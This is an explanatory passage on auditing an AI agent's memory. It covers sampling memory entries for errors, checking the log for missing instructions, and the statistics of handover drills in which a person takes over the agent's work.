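This calculation assumes that every entry is equally important and that errors are independent, but neither is true of an agent's memory. If 40 of the 4,000 entries are standing rules, more than half of random samples of 60 will contain none of them. The firm should therefore check every rule, every promise and every payment due soon, and sample only the rest. One bad summary may also produce a dozen errors, so the sample should include entries from many dates.

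Checking entries from the memory can reveal false entries but not missing ones. To find missing entries, the firm has to draw instructions and events from the log and look for them in the memory. METR's investigators similarly tested how complete their transcripts were by drawing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

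The same arithmetic applies to the drills. At 95% confidence, one successful drill is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, and ten successes in a row with a rate of up to 26%. Few firms will run enough drills to show that a takeover is safe, but even one drill can uncover a missing rule or an unreadable file. After fixing the problem, the firm needs a different person for the next drill, because the first person already knows about Harlan.
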